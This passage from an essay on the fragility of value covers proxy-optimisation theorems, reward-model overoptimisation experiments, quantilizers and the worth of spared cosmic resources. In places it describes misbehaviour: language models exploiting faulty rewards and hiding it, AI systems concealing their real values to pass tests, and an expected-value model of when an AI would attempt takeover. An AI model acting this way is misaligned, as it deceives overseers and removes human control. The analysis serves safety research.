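Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain which worlds are likely to satisfy Compactness. They define an attribute's sensitivity, a local version of value-efficiency, as the extra true utility from raising the attribute slightly, divided by the extra cost. Compactness holds if costs and utilities add up across attributes, each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and raising any attribute always costs at least some minimum amount per unit. In such a world, the robot keeps increasing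 attributes that matter less and less by reducing attributes that matter more.

### What if the floors are not so low?

Theorem 2 shows only that the result would be terrible if some floor were low enough. One of Neth's two main objections to using it to explain why proxies fail is that actual floors may be too high. For example, when the happiness optimiser started with 2 units of each good, it increased true utility, because beauty reached its floor before the loss outweighed the gain in happiness.

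This objection is more serious for some attributes than for others. Nobody can have less than zero knowledge or friends, so an optimiser that ignores knowledge or friendship can at worst remove all of it. But wellbeing can be negative, and its floor may be extremely low. The theorem's unlimited losses are therefore a better model of a system that ignores suffering than of one that ignores art. The model also requires that causing more suffering frees some resources for the proxy. Suffering subroutines would meet this condition if inflicting pain took fewer resources than any other way of controlling workers.

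Neth's other objection is that Compactness rules out every utility function with a lower limit. Suppose no state can have a utility below −100. Then every state that satisfies the resource constraint has a utility of at least −100, and the set of these states is unbounded because the amount of each thing can decrease without limit, so Compactness fails. But a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The theorem also can't apply to moral views on which value has both an upper and a lower bound.

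Neth therefore replaces Compactness with two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that, in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one attribute the proxy ignores is above its floor. Theorem 1 implies that maximising the proxy puts all the ignored attributes at their floors, so the resulting state can't maximise true utility. Neth compares the attributes to people bargaining over a fixed supply of resources. The proxy represents only some of them, and it would be surprising if the best agreement left all the others with nothing.

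Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some ignored attribute is above its floor today, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its floor is worse than the world today. If this holds, maximising the proxy leaves the world worse than it was. Neth's example is an academic department that counts publications as a proxy for successful research. Publishing more papers that are slightly less significant might be an improvement, but if the department reduces significance to the minimum, no number of papers will make up for it.

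These conditions are much easier to accept than Compactness, but they don't determine how much value is lost. Minimal Balance guarantees some ideal proxy loss, but that loss may be tiny. When ten goods were close substitutes (r = 0.9 in the earlier table), the best plan gave resources to all ten, so Minimal Balance held, yet an optimiser that left one out still achieved 99% of the possible value.

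Actual Balance also becomes harder to satisfy as the optimiser gains resources. If the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, the condition holds with the original resource limit of 20, because a world without beauty can't match the present utility of 6. With a limit of two million, such a world can reach 20.9, and the condition fails. If goods add up, a system that controls a galaxy may improve on today's world even though it has destroyed several things we value. But if beauty is essential to everything else, no quantity of resources can make up for losing it. Whether the Balance conditions hold therefore also depends on how well one good can substitute for another.

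### Objectives that pass almost every test

Grace's challenge was about learned values, which may be slightly wrong without ignoring any attribute. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They imagine researchers who train an agent until its values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let it optimise the world. They ask whether an agent with catastrophic values could pass such a test.

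The paper's definition of "catastrophic" is demanding. As the agent's optimising power grows without limit, expected true utility must approach its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and optimisation method. The paper also defines partial catastrophes, in which expected true utility ends at or below some chosen level η.

In the finite framework, the world has a finite number of states, and the test allows the agent to disagree with humans about at most a fraction β of them. If humans regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass once the test allows a single disagreement. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent controlling two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The trains crash if both turn.

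| Outcome | True utility | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent values three of the four outcomes correctly, but it values the crash most. One type of optimiser in the paper multiplies the starting probability of each outcome by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value for that outcome and k is its optimising power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four outcomes are equally likely at first, the probability of a crash is 25%. A weak optimiser with these values would be only slightly more dangerous than chance, since the probability rises to just 31% when k = 1. It rises to 70% when k = 10 and to more than 99.99% when k = 100.

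Ruling out such agents becomes impractical as the world gets larger. Twenty switches have more than a million possible settings, and the agent could misjudge just one of them and rank it highest. Ruling them out is easier if humans regard many states as perfect, because a catastrophic agent has to misjudge all of those as well as one terrible state. If humans assign at least three different values and regard 100 out of 1,000 states as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass only if the test allows at least 101 disagreements.

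In the continuous framework, a state is a point in a space with any number of dimensions, and its value can be any number from 0 to 1. The test now allows errors of up to α everywhere and larger errors in a small fraction β of cases. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic agent can always pass, however small α and β are.

The proof constructs such an agent. It starts with the correct values and trims them slightly at the top and bottom, so that no ordinary state scores 1. It then adds a thin spike at the worst possible state, where the agent's value rises to 1. Another thin spike, pointing downwards, keeps the agent's lowest value at 0. The spikes can be arbitrarily thin, so they take up too little of the space to affect the test. The agent now values the worst possible state above all others, and with enough optimising power it will bring that state about.

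Thin spikes seem artificial, but a rough calculation suggests that random tests can miss large errors even when values change gradually. Suppose that neither the agent's value nor the true one can change by more than 2 over a distance of 1. If they differ by 1 at some point, they must still differ by at least a half everywhere within a distance of 1/8. On a line of length 1, this region covers between an eighth and a quarter of the possibilities, so a few random tests would probably find it. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, it covers at most about two billionths, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss it, and the real world has far more than ten dimensions.

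Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that these agents exist. Training might almost never produce one. They call their spiked values "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strong test to agree well with human values. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, which would make spikes unlikely, but a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

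An error that is simple to describe can also be dangerous. The research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of value changes about one bit and leads to the worst possible outcome, though it adds that small changes usually have small effects. A reversed sign is easy to notice, because the system would give the wrong answer to almost every question. Errors that are both simple and hard to notice are more worrying. An example is the rule that more novelty is always better, which seems almost perfect until someone has a great deal of novelty.

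### The right goods in the wrong proportions

The paper's third framework assumes that training has succeeded in a different respect. The agent cares about every attribute that humans care about and always prefers more of each. Its only possible fault is trading them off at the wrong rates.

Such an agent ends up on the efficient frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing, but it could be anywhere on that frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that it can cause a partial catastrophe at level η if and only if some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. Wrong trade-offs alone can therefore produce an outcome as bad as the worst point on the frontier, but no worse.

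In their example, an agent runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and cares about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It can buy expensive ingredients for a few excellent meals or cheap ones for many poor meals. Serving as many meals as possible is one end of the frontier, so some agents that value satisfaction will still sacrifice it completely.

This qualifies a result from the previous section, where an optimiser that spent 1% of its budget on friendship achieved most of the possible value. A good can have some weight in an objective and still get none of the budget. Suppose that true utility is 2a + b, while the agent maximises a + 2b. If resources limit a + b to 10, the agent spends everything on b and achieves a true utility of 10 out of a possible 20, or 50%. If resources instead limit a² + b² to 100, each additional unit of b uses more resources than the last, so the same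 agent chooses about 4.5 of a and 8.9 of b. It then achieves 17.9 out of 22.4, or 80%.

The worst point on the second frontier, with a at 0 and b at 10, has a true utility of 10, or 45% of the maximum. No agent that values both goods can do worse on this frontier, however badly it trades one off against the other. If the two goods multiplied instead of adding, the same point would have a true utility of 0.

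A complete catastrophe, in which the agent chooses the worst feasible state, could happen only if that state were on the efficient frontier, so that no other feasible state had more of one good without less of another. Cross and colleagues say that this is possible but not very natural. In most worlds one can make things worse by destroying some of everything, which this agent would never do. An agent that cares about all the right things is therefore much safer than one that is right about most states, even though both are "nearly right".

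### Where the error has to be small

The bound at the start of this section guarantees a good result, while the theorems allow terrible ones. They are compatible because the bound requires the proxy to be accurate everywhere, and the theorems are about proxies that are badly wrong in some places. A sharper version of the bound identifies the places that matter:

u(m) − u(p) ≤ [u(m) − û(m)] + [û(p) − u(p)]

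The first bracket is how much the proxy underrates the best state, and the second is how much it overrates the state it scores highest. The inequality holds because û(p) is at least as high as û(m). Errors in any other state make no difference. The railway agent rates the best outcome correctly, so the first bracket is 0, but it overrates the crash by 1. The bound therefore allows a loss of up to 1, and the actual loss is 0.9.

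We can also compare the result with the status quo by replacing m with the current state s₀. Developers can study the current state closely, so suppose the proxy rates it correctly. The optimiser can then make the world worse only by choosing a future that the proxy overrates. If the proxy underrates a wonderful future, the loss compared with the ideal may be enormous, but that error alone can't leave us worse off than we are now.

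A maximiser tends to find overrated futures because it searches for high scores. If a proxy greatly overrates one future in a million, a random choice will almost certainly avoid that future, but a maximiser that considers all million will choose it if the error gives it the highest score. This is why agreement with humans in 99.9999% of cases provides so little protection in the finite framework.

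The optimiser also has to find the overrated future and be able to bring it about. An overrated future that a million random tests would miss is just as hard for an agent to find by random search. The danger is that a deployed system may search far more cleverly than its testers did, and may control resources they didn't have. Testers can reduce this difference by using optimisation themselves to look for futures that the proxy overrates. But they also have to recognise that those futures are bad, which may be difficult if they are very unlike anything people know.

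Restricting what the optimiser can change also helps. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a robot that can't affect the attributes its proxy leaves out. If the proxy equals true utility with those attributes held at their current levels, every gain the robot makes in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to build a robot that leaves a large and unknown set of attributes alone. They also prove that changing the proxy over time can help. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which optimise less forcefully.

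### How much time is there to correct mistakes?

Grace thinks many arguments for fragility assume that an AI takes over the world suddenly and then keeps its values forever. If AI systems instead gradually become a large part of the world, people can modify them and build better ones. The outcome then depends on whether people correct the systems' values faster than the systems gain influence.

Grace adds that the world already contains many powerful agents whose goals differ from those of humanity as a whole, including corporations and political movements. Laws, social pressure and individual campaigners keep correcting them, though far from perfectly. She finds the present situation alarming too, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfect AI would make it worse.

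How fast people correct these errors could make a large difference. Suppose that AI systems will make most decisions twelve years from now, and that the greatest error in their values, in any feasible state, is now 0.2. If people halve this error every three years, it will fall to 0.0125, and the bound guarantees a future worth at least 0.975. If they halve it only every twelve years, it will fall to 0.1, and the bound guarantees only 0.8. These numbers are invented, and the greatest error would be hard to measure, since it may occur in a state nobody has thought of. People can also correct only the errors they can see, so they would miss those of a system that hid its real values to pass tests.

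### Would a slightly wrong AI try to take over?

The fragility of value is a reason to expect that people would dislike what an AI did after taking over, but it is less clearly a reason to expect a takeover.

Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to a future it controls, h to a future in which people stay in control, and 0 to a failed takeover. If it cares about nothing else, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success is greater than h. If that chance is 99.9%, the AI will try even if it values the human future at 0.99. Value therefore need not be fragile for an AI to attempt a takeover. In principle, an AI with perfect values might also have a reason to take control, if it expected to run the world slightly better than people would.

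If a takeover has only a 10% chance of success, fragility matters much more. An AI that values the human future at 0.99 will leave people in control, and one that values it at 0.01 will attempt the takeover. The AI's choice depends on how good our preferred future would be by its values, whereas most of this section is about how good its preferred future would be by ours. A paperclip maximiser would find a universe full of happy people nearly worthless, as we would find a universe full of paperclips. If small differences in values lead to very different ideal futures, an AI with almost human values might also have little to gain from leaving people in control.

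Fragility isn't always mutual. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be content with a universe of lifeless paperclips, while a paperclip maximiser would place no value on that person's ideal future if it contained no paperclips. An AI that wanted only one paperclip would be almost completely satisfied by a human future, because people could easily make one for it. An AI might also refuse to seize power because it objects to doing so, whatever it thinks of the resulting future.

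Conflict therefore depends on more than how closely two sets of values agree. If people could credibly promise the AI some of what it wants, h would rise, and the AI would need a higher chance of success before attempting a takeover. An AI that gave some weight to what people want would have a higher h even without such a promise.

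## Does optimising less keep more of the value?

The theorems about faulty proxies describe systems that optimise without limit. In several of the examples, true utility peaked well before the proxy did, so a system that optimised less might keep most of the value. Researchers have measured this effect in language models and proposed several ways to limit optimisation.

### Pushing a language model against its proxy

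Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then train the language model to give answers that get a high score from the reward model. This score is a proxy for what people want.

Measuring how far the proxy diverges from people's real preferences would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its "gold" score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models as proxies. They could then optimise against a proxy and check the gold score along the way.

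They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is used. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers x, where Q(x) is the probability of answer x before optimisation and P(x) is its probability afterwards. For example, a system that always gives an answer it used to give one time in a thousand has a KL divergence of log 1,000, or about 6.9. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

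Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model's average, they found that two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, with the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain disappears at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times for reinforcement learning. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gold score by taking the proxy's top-scored answer out of about 150. Taking the top-scored answer out of about 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer.

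Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β, so people could optimise against them for longer before the gold score fell. More training data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, which suggests it didn't exploit the proxy's errors any faster. But they compared only two language model sizes.

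*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4, another language model, preferred the trained model's answers. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Such training has a known fault of teaching models to write longer answers, but correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

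More recent systems may not follow these curves. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the pattern might break down once models could. Neth cites work from 2025 in which language models exploited faulty rewards in coding tasks and obscured what they had done. A smooth curve from 2022 is therefore weak evidence that a stronger system would get worse gradually enough for people to notice.

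Overoptimisation also doesn't always happen. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a random one. As the agent optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The other 80.7% weren't necessarily successes, because optimising a proxy can leave the true reward far below its maximum without ever making it fall.

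### When the proxy's errors have heavy tails

Developers often try to keep a system close to its original behaviour by penalising KL divergence from that behaviour in the proxy score. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty only had an effect similar to stopping training earlier, and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that such a penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Enormous errors are then rare, but still likely enough that the penalty can fail.

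Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. Errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A system could make them happen one time in a thousand and otherwise behave as before. Its average proxy score would rise by roughly a thousand or more, but its KL divergence from its original behaviour would be only about 0.03, less than that of choosing the better of two answers. By producing larger errors less often, it could raise the average score without limit while the divergence shrank towards zero.

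True utility ends up about where it started, so the word "catastrophic" is misleading here. This result depends on true utility having light tails. If one outcome in a thousand were bad enough, average true utility would fall.

If true utility and the error are independent and both have light tails, and true utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true utility without limit. For example, suppose true utility and the error both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. On average, half of any proxy score is then true utility, so an outcome that scores 4 has an expected true utility of 2, and one that scores 10 has 5. More optimisation therefore always raises expected true utility in this case, even though the proxy overstates it.

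This result depends on the proxy's error being independent of true utility. In an example based on one by Kwa and colleagues, true utility is normally distributed around 0, and the proxy is exactly right except when true utility is between −1 and 1, where it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outcomes that the proxy overrates, and expected true utility never exceeds 1, however high the required score.

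Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models. The scores of ordinary generated text looked light-tailed, though the results for random text were less clear for one model. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so extreme errors may still exist. Light-tailed, independent errors would not cause overoptimisation, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors Gao and colleagues encountered were not independent of quality.

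The result that a very high score is no evidence of high value requires value to have a much lighter tail than the error. If a few uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, a very high score is more likely to reflect real value. Capping the proxy would remove its extreme errors, but it could also remove the incentive to look for the best futures. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about share trading, where a system with a capped reward has no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

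### What a gold score doesn't measure

The experiments by Gao and colleagues included the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, described as a structural vulnerability that lets water in. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

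The experiments count errors of the proxy, such as the tornado, but not errors of the gold model, such as the pothole. Gao and colleagues say that the gap between the gold score and what people really want is another source of overoptimisation, and that leaving it out is the main limitation of their work.

Gold scores also can't be converted into shares of value. A score of zero represents the average answer of the original language model rather than extinction, and the unit is the standard deviation of the gold scores. A score that falls back to zero therefore means only that people have lost the benefit of optimisation. The tasks were short answers to single questions, so the language model couldn't take resources away from anything else people value, whereas competition for resources causes the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The experiments are good evidence that overoptimisation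 occurs in trained systems, but they don't provide an estimate of how much value a far more powerful system would lose.

### Stopping early

If true utility rises before it falls, the simplest remedy is to stop optimising near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues found a way to do this without observing the true reward.

The method represents each possible behaviour of a system by how often it takes each action in each situation. These behaviours are the points of a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Optimisation moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then turns to follow that face. Suppose the true reward's direction is known to be within 30° of the proxy's. Any step at less than 60° to the proxy's direction must then also raise the true reward, because the two angles add up to less than 90°. A step at 70°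 might be at 100° to the true reward's direction and lower the true reward, so the system should stop before taking it.

This rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Because the rule is based on the worst case for the true reward, it often stops optimisation when going further would have been safe.

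It also needs a limit on how wrong the proxy is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance where optimisation becomes harmful. Developers can't fully specify what they want, and training with finite data and computing power never achieves even the specified goal exactly. Without a mathematical description of these errors, nobody can tell which are harmless and which would become disastrous under strong optimisation. The paper concludes that there should be a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

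The successful prediction by Gao and colleagues doesn't refute this argument, because they had a gold score to fit their curve to. A safe limit only has to be below the turning point, though, so choosing one doesn't require knowing exactly where that point is. It still requires some knowledge of the errors, and a limit set without that knowledge could be too high to help or so low that it wastes most of the benefit.

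Neth suggests a rule that needs no advance knowledge. Under it, people optimise the best proxy they have, stop if true utility starts to fall, and then look for a better one. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. The rule may not lead to the best future. It may not even improve on the present, because the first step could make things worse.

Delays can make the rule much less effective. In the earlier content recommendation example, true utility rose from 17.6 to 20, then fell to 19.5 and 16. Someone who immediately notices the first fall stops at 19.5. Someone whose information arrives one stage late stops at 16, which is worse than never starting. People may also misjudge the cause of a fall, since a natural disaster can reduce true utility while the system is doing good. And the rule works only if people can stop the system and the damage is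 still reversible.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

A quantilizer limits how hard a system searches, without relying on anyone to notice when things go wrong. Cross and colleagues credit the idea to a 2016 paper by Taylor. Someone specifies a trusted distribution of actions, such as the plans that careful people would propose. The system ranks these actions by the proxy and chooses at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 0.01, it picks a random plan from the best-scoring 1%.

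The guarantee follows from a short calculation. Let p(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and let h(a) be its harm, which is never negative. The quantilizer raises the probability of each action in the top fraction to p(a)/q and reduces the probability of every other action to zero. Therefore:

expected harm = sum over the top fraction of h(a) × p(a)/q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

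With q = 0.01, the system's expected harm is at most a hundred times that of the trusted distribution, however bad the proxy is.

Suppose people's ordinary plans have values spread evenly between 0 and 100 points, and the proxy ranks them correctly. One plan in a million is a catastrophe worth −10,000 points, but the proxy ranks it above every ordinary plan. The table shows what happens as the system becomes more selective.

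| Fraction sampled (q) | Chance of the catastrophe | Expected value in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50.0 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 94.9 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 98.5 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 89.9 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100 | −1.0 |
| 0.0001% | certain | −10,000 |

Moderate selection achieves nearly all the available value, while a full maximiser always chooses the catastrophe. The best fraction q here is about 1.4%, but calculating it requires knowing how common and how bad the catastrophe is. A cautious designer with less information would choose a larger q. At 10%, the system scores only about 4 points below the best choice, and it would still do well if the catastrophe were a hundred times as common.

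Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because choosing from n answers makes no answer more than n times as likely. The experiments with language models therefore also suggest how quantilizers might perform. The gold score improved under moderate selection and fell under extreme selection, as expected value does in the table.

The guarantee applies only to one choice from one distribution. If a system makes ten decisions in a row and takes each from the top tenth, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. To keep the original bound, the system has to choose whole plans instead of single steps. The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution being safe, and even careful people might sometimes propose disastrous plans.

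A low limit on harm also doesn't imply a benefit. The theorems by Kwa and colleagues cover a system that chooses at random among all outcomes with a proxy score above some threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the proxy's error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, then as the threshold rises, expected true utility returns to that of the trusted distribution, because high scores increasingly result from error rather than utility.

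### Changing the proxy

Optimising less gives up less value if people can replace a proxy before it fails. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of training a new reward model at regular intervals. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a distance d into k stages adds βd log k to the gold score. By their formula, the gold score also peaks k times as high, at k times the distance. They expect the estimate to fail for large k, because the formula doesn't hold over very short distances.

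Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a related result for the model in which a robot optimises an incomplete proxy. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off at once, since it might gain a tiny amount on the proxy by destroying a vast amount of something the proxy ignores. They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from an ignored attribute only to use them for the proxy. People give it a proxy containing the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are those where a small increase in resources adds the most true utility. Small changes are then certain to increase true utility, because they move resources from attributes with lower sensitivity to those with higher sensitivity. When the order of sensitivity changes, people update the proxy.

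In the content recommendation example, the scarcest attribute always has the highest sensitivity. So if revenue and quality are both 2 and diversity and wellbeing are both about 6.8, the right proxy consists of revenue and quality. It remains right until all four attributes reach 5, which is the best possible state.

The theorem can also stop guaranteeing an improvement while true utility is still far below its maximum. Suppose the proxy can include only two attributes, and revenue, quality and diversity are all 2 while wellbeing is about 9.4. The first three tie for the highest sensitivity, so the guarantee no longer applies, although true utility is only about 15.4 out of a possible 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can reach the best state if the robot also keeps every attribute outside the proxy constant. Each new proxy then contains the most and the least sensitive attributes,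 so the robot moves resources from the least sensitive to the most sensitive.

These results assume that the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and that it doesn't interfere with the updates. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, but they use proxies because they can't do this. This is a serious objection to the guarantee of reaching the best state, but it matters less for the general idea, since people may recognise that wellbeing has become scarce without being able to measure it. Another option is to optimise several proxies at once and require good results on all of them, but this fails if they all ignore the same thing.

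### What restraint costs

Each of these methods keeps the system near behaviour that people already understand. This loses little value if such behaviour can lead to a very good future, but a lot if only deliberate search would find the best futures.

Suppose one in a trillion of the plans people might propose would lead to the best feasible future. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% would choose that plan with probability at most one in ten billion. To have an even chance of choosing it, the system would have to sample from the top two trillionths, and the bound on harm would rise to 500 billion times that of the trusted distribution. The bound would then guarantee nothing, even if only one ordinary plan in a billion were catastrophic. A quantilizer would never choose a plan that nobody would propose, however small the fraction it samples from.

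The value of restraint depends on the moral view. Suppose a restrained system would certainly produce the common-sense utopia, while an unrestrained one has a 1% chance of producing the best feasible future and a 99% chance of causing extinction. The unrestrained system has an expected value of 0.01. With the illustrative values from the beginning, the restrained system is worth 0.8 on a bounded view, which is far better, but only 0.0001 on a linear view, which makes the unrestrained system a hundred times as good. If failure would mean a future worth −1 instead of extinction, the unrestrained system's expected value falls to −0.98, and restraint is better even on the linear view.

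This comparison assumes the restraint is permanent. If the people in the common-sense utopia could later learn to recognise overrated futures and search for better ones more safely, the restrained system would be worth more than 0.0001 on the linear view. Even a 2% chance of their eventually reaching the best feasible future would make the restrained system better than the reckless one.

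## How much would a small part of the universe's resources be worth?

Another way to limit the damage is to reserve a small part of the universe for people and let a narrow optimiser pursue its goal everywhere else. Suppose a paperclip maximiser converts every galaxy it can reach except one into paperclips, and people fill the remaining galaxy with the best lives they can create. The result could be nearly perfect or nearly worthless, depending on how value grows with resources.

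### From one star to 20 billion galaxies

On a linear view, each galaxy adds separately to the total value. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, with 20 billion galaxies within reach, an ideal civilisation spread across the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. To achieve that much, its people would have to use the galaxy about as efficiently as possible, since ordinary uses may produce far less value than the best ones.

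This calculation assumes that nobody else would use the other galaxies well. If aliens would otherwise use 99% of them equally well, humanity could add only the value of the remaining 200 million. The Milky Way's share of that value would rise to one 200-millionth, which is still tiny.

In *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) puts the number of stars in the affectable universe at about 10²². On a linear view, a single star system is therefore worth at most about 10⁻²². The common-sense utopia occupies only our solar system, so its illustrative value of 0.0001, which stands for any tiny positive number, would be far too high if taken literally.

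On a bounded view, the share depends on how soon value approaches its ceiling. Let K be the amount of resources that produces 80% of the highest possible value when people use it well, and suppose that each further K closes 80% of the remaining gap. The value of an amount x is then

value = 1 − 0.2^(x/K)

Many other formulas level off similarly. The table uses three values of K and gives each result as a share of the value of using everything within reach.

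| Resources that people use well | Linear view | K is all 20 billion galaxies | K is one galaxy | K is one star system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star system | 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.8 |
| A million star systems | 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000003 | about 1 |
| One galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.8 | about 1 |
| 1% of all galaxies | 0.01 | 0.02 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Half of all galaxies | 0.5 | 0.69 | about 1 | about 1 |

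A ceiling on value makes a small part of the universe valuable only if the ceiling is low. If it takes all 20 billion galaxies to reach 80% of the ceiling, one galaxy is worth just twice as much as on a linear view. If a single star system is enough, a maximiser could take almost the whole universe and still leave people with 80% of the achievable value.

### Is the linear view too extreme?

A linear view implies some strange comparisons. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. If the utopia is worth 10⁻²² as much as a near-best future, the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as good as the utopia. The gamble would still be better if its chance of success were one in 10²¹, and philosophers call views with such implications fanatical.

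One reply is that someone can accept this ranking and still forbid gambling with everyone's lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree, but they think the ranking itself is flawed.

Another reply is that extra resources may add less and less value even for a classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, because they might aim for the highest chance of producing infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would raise that chance by less than the one before. A spared galaxy could then be worth much more than one 20-billionth of the total value, but only if its inhabitants devoted it to this search, which few people would think to do.

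Views on which value grows faster than resources are even more extreme. They could justify accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner.

### What does the ceiling apply to?

The obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural version limits the value of the whole universe, but they argue that this makes almost no practical difference. The part of the universe we can observe is tiny compared with the whole, which may be infinite, so vast numbers of alien civilisations probably exist. Humanity can then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range even a value function with a ceiling is almost linear.

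Suppose that other civilisations use a million times as many resources as we can reach, and that this brings the universe to 80% of its ceiling. By the formula above, half of our resources would produce 50.00002% of the value we could add. A spared galaxy would therefore be worth about as little as it would be on a linear view.

This makes the value of a spared galaxy depend on aliens we will never meet. If we are alone, the ceiling applies only to what we create, and one galaxy may be nearly enough to reach it. If there are a million other civilisations, the galaxy adds almost no value. If the universe already contains infinite flourishing, its value may have reached the ceiling, so nothing people do could add to it.

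One can avoid this dependence by applying the ceiling to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. If that ceiling is low, a single star system could be worth more than half as much as the best feasible future. But with a ceiling on our contribution, a plan can rank higher even though it gives the universe worse prospects.

For example, suppose aliens will create either 0 or 4 units of value, with equal probability, and any human contribution above 5 units counts as 5. Plan A adds 5 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 5 or 9. Plan B adds 10 units if the aliens create nothing and 2 if they create 4, so the universe ends up with 10 or 6. Plan B is at least as likely as Plan A to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. But the human contribution counts as 5 on average under Plan A and only 3.5 under Plan B, so this view recommends Plan A, which violates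 stochastic dominance.

### Counting goods and bads together or separately

A low ceiling on our contribution still doesn't determine what a spared star system is worth, because the rest of the universe may contain suffering. Let g be the amount of good in a future and b the amount of bad, both measured in star systems' worth. Let f(x) be 1 − 0.2ˣ, with f(−x) = −f(x). There are two ways to apply the ceiling:

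counting together: value = f(g − b)

counting separately: value = f(g) − f(b)

Suppose one future has ten flourishing star systems and one full of misery, while a smaller future has five flourishing systems and no misery. If we count the good and the bad together, both futures are worth more than 0.999, and the larger one is slightly better. If we count them separately, the misery subtracts 0.8 from the larger future's value of 1, leaving 0.2, so the smaller future is far better.

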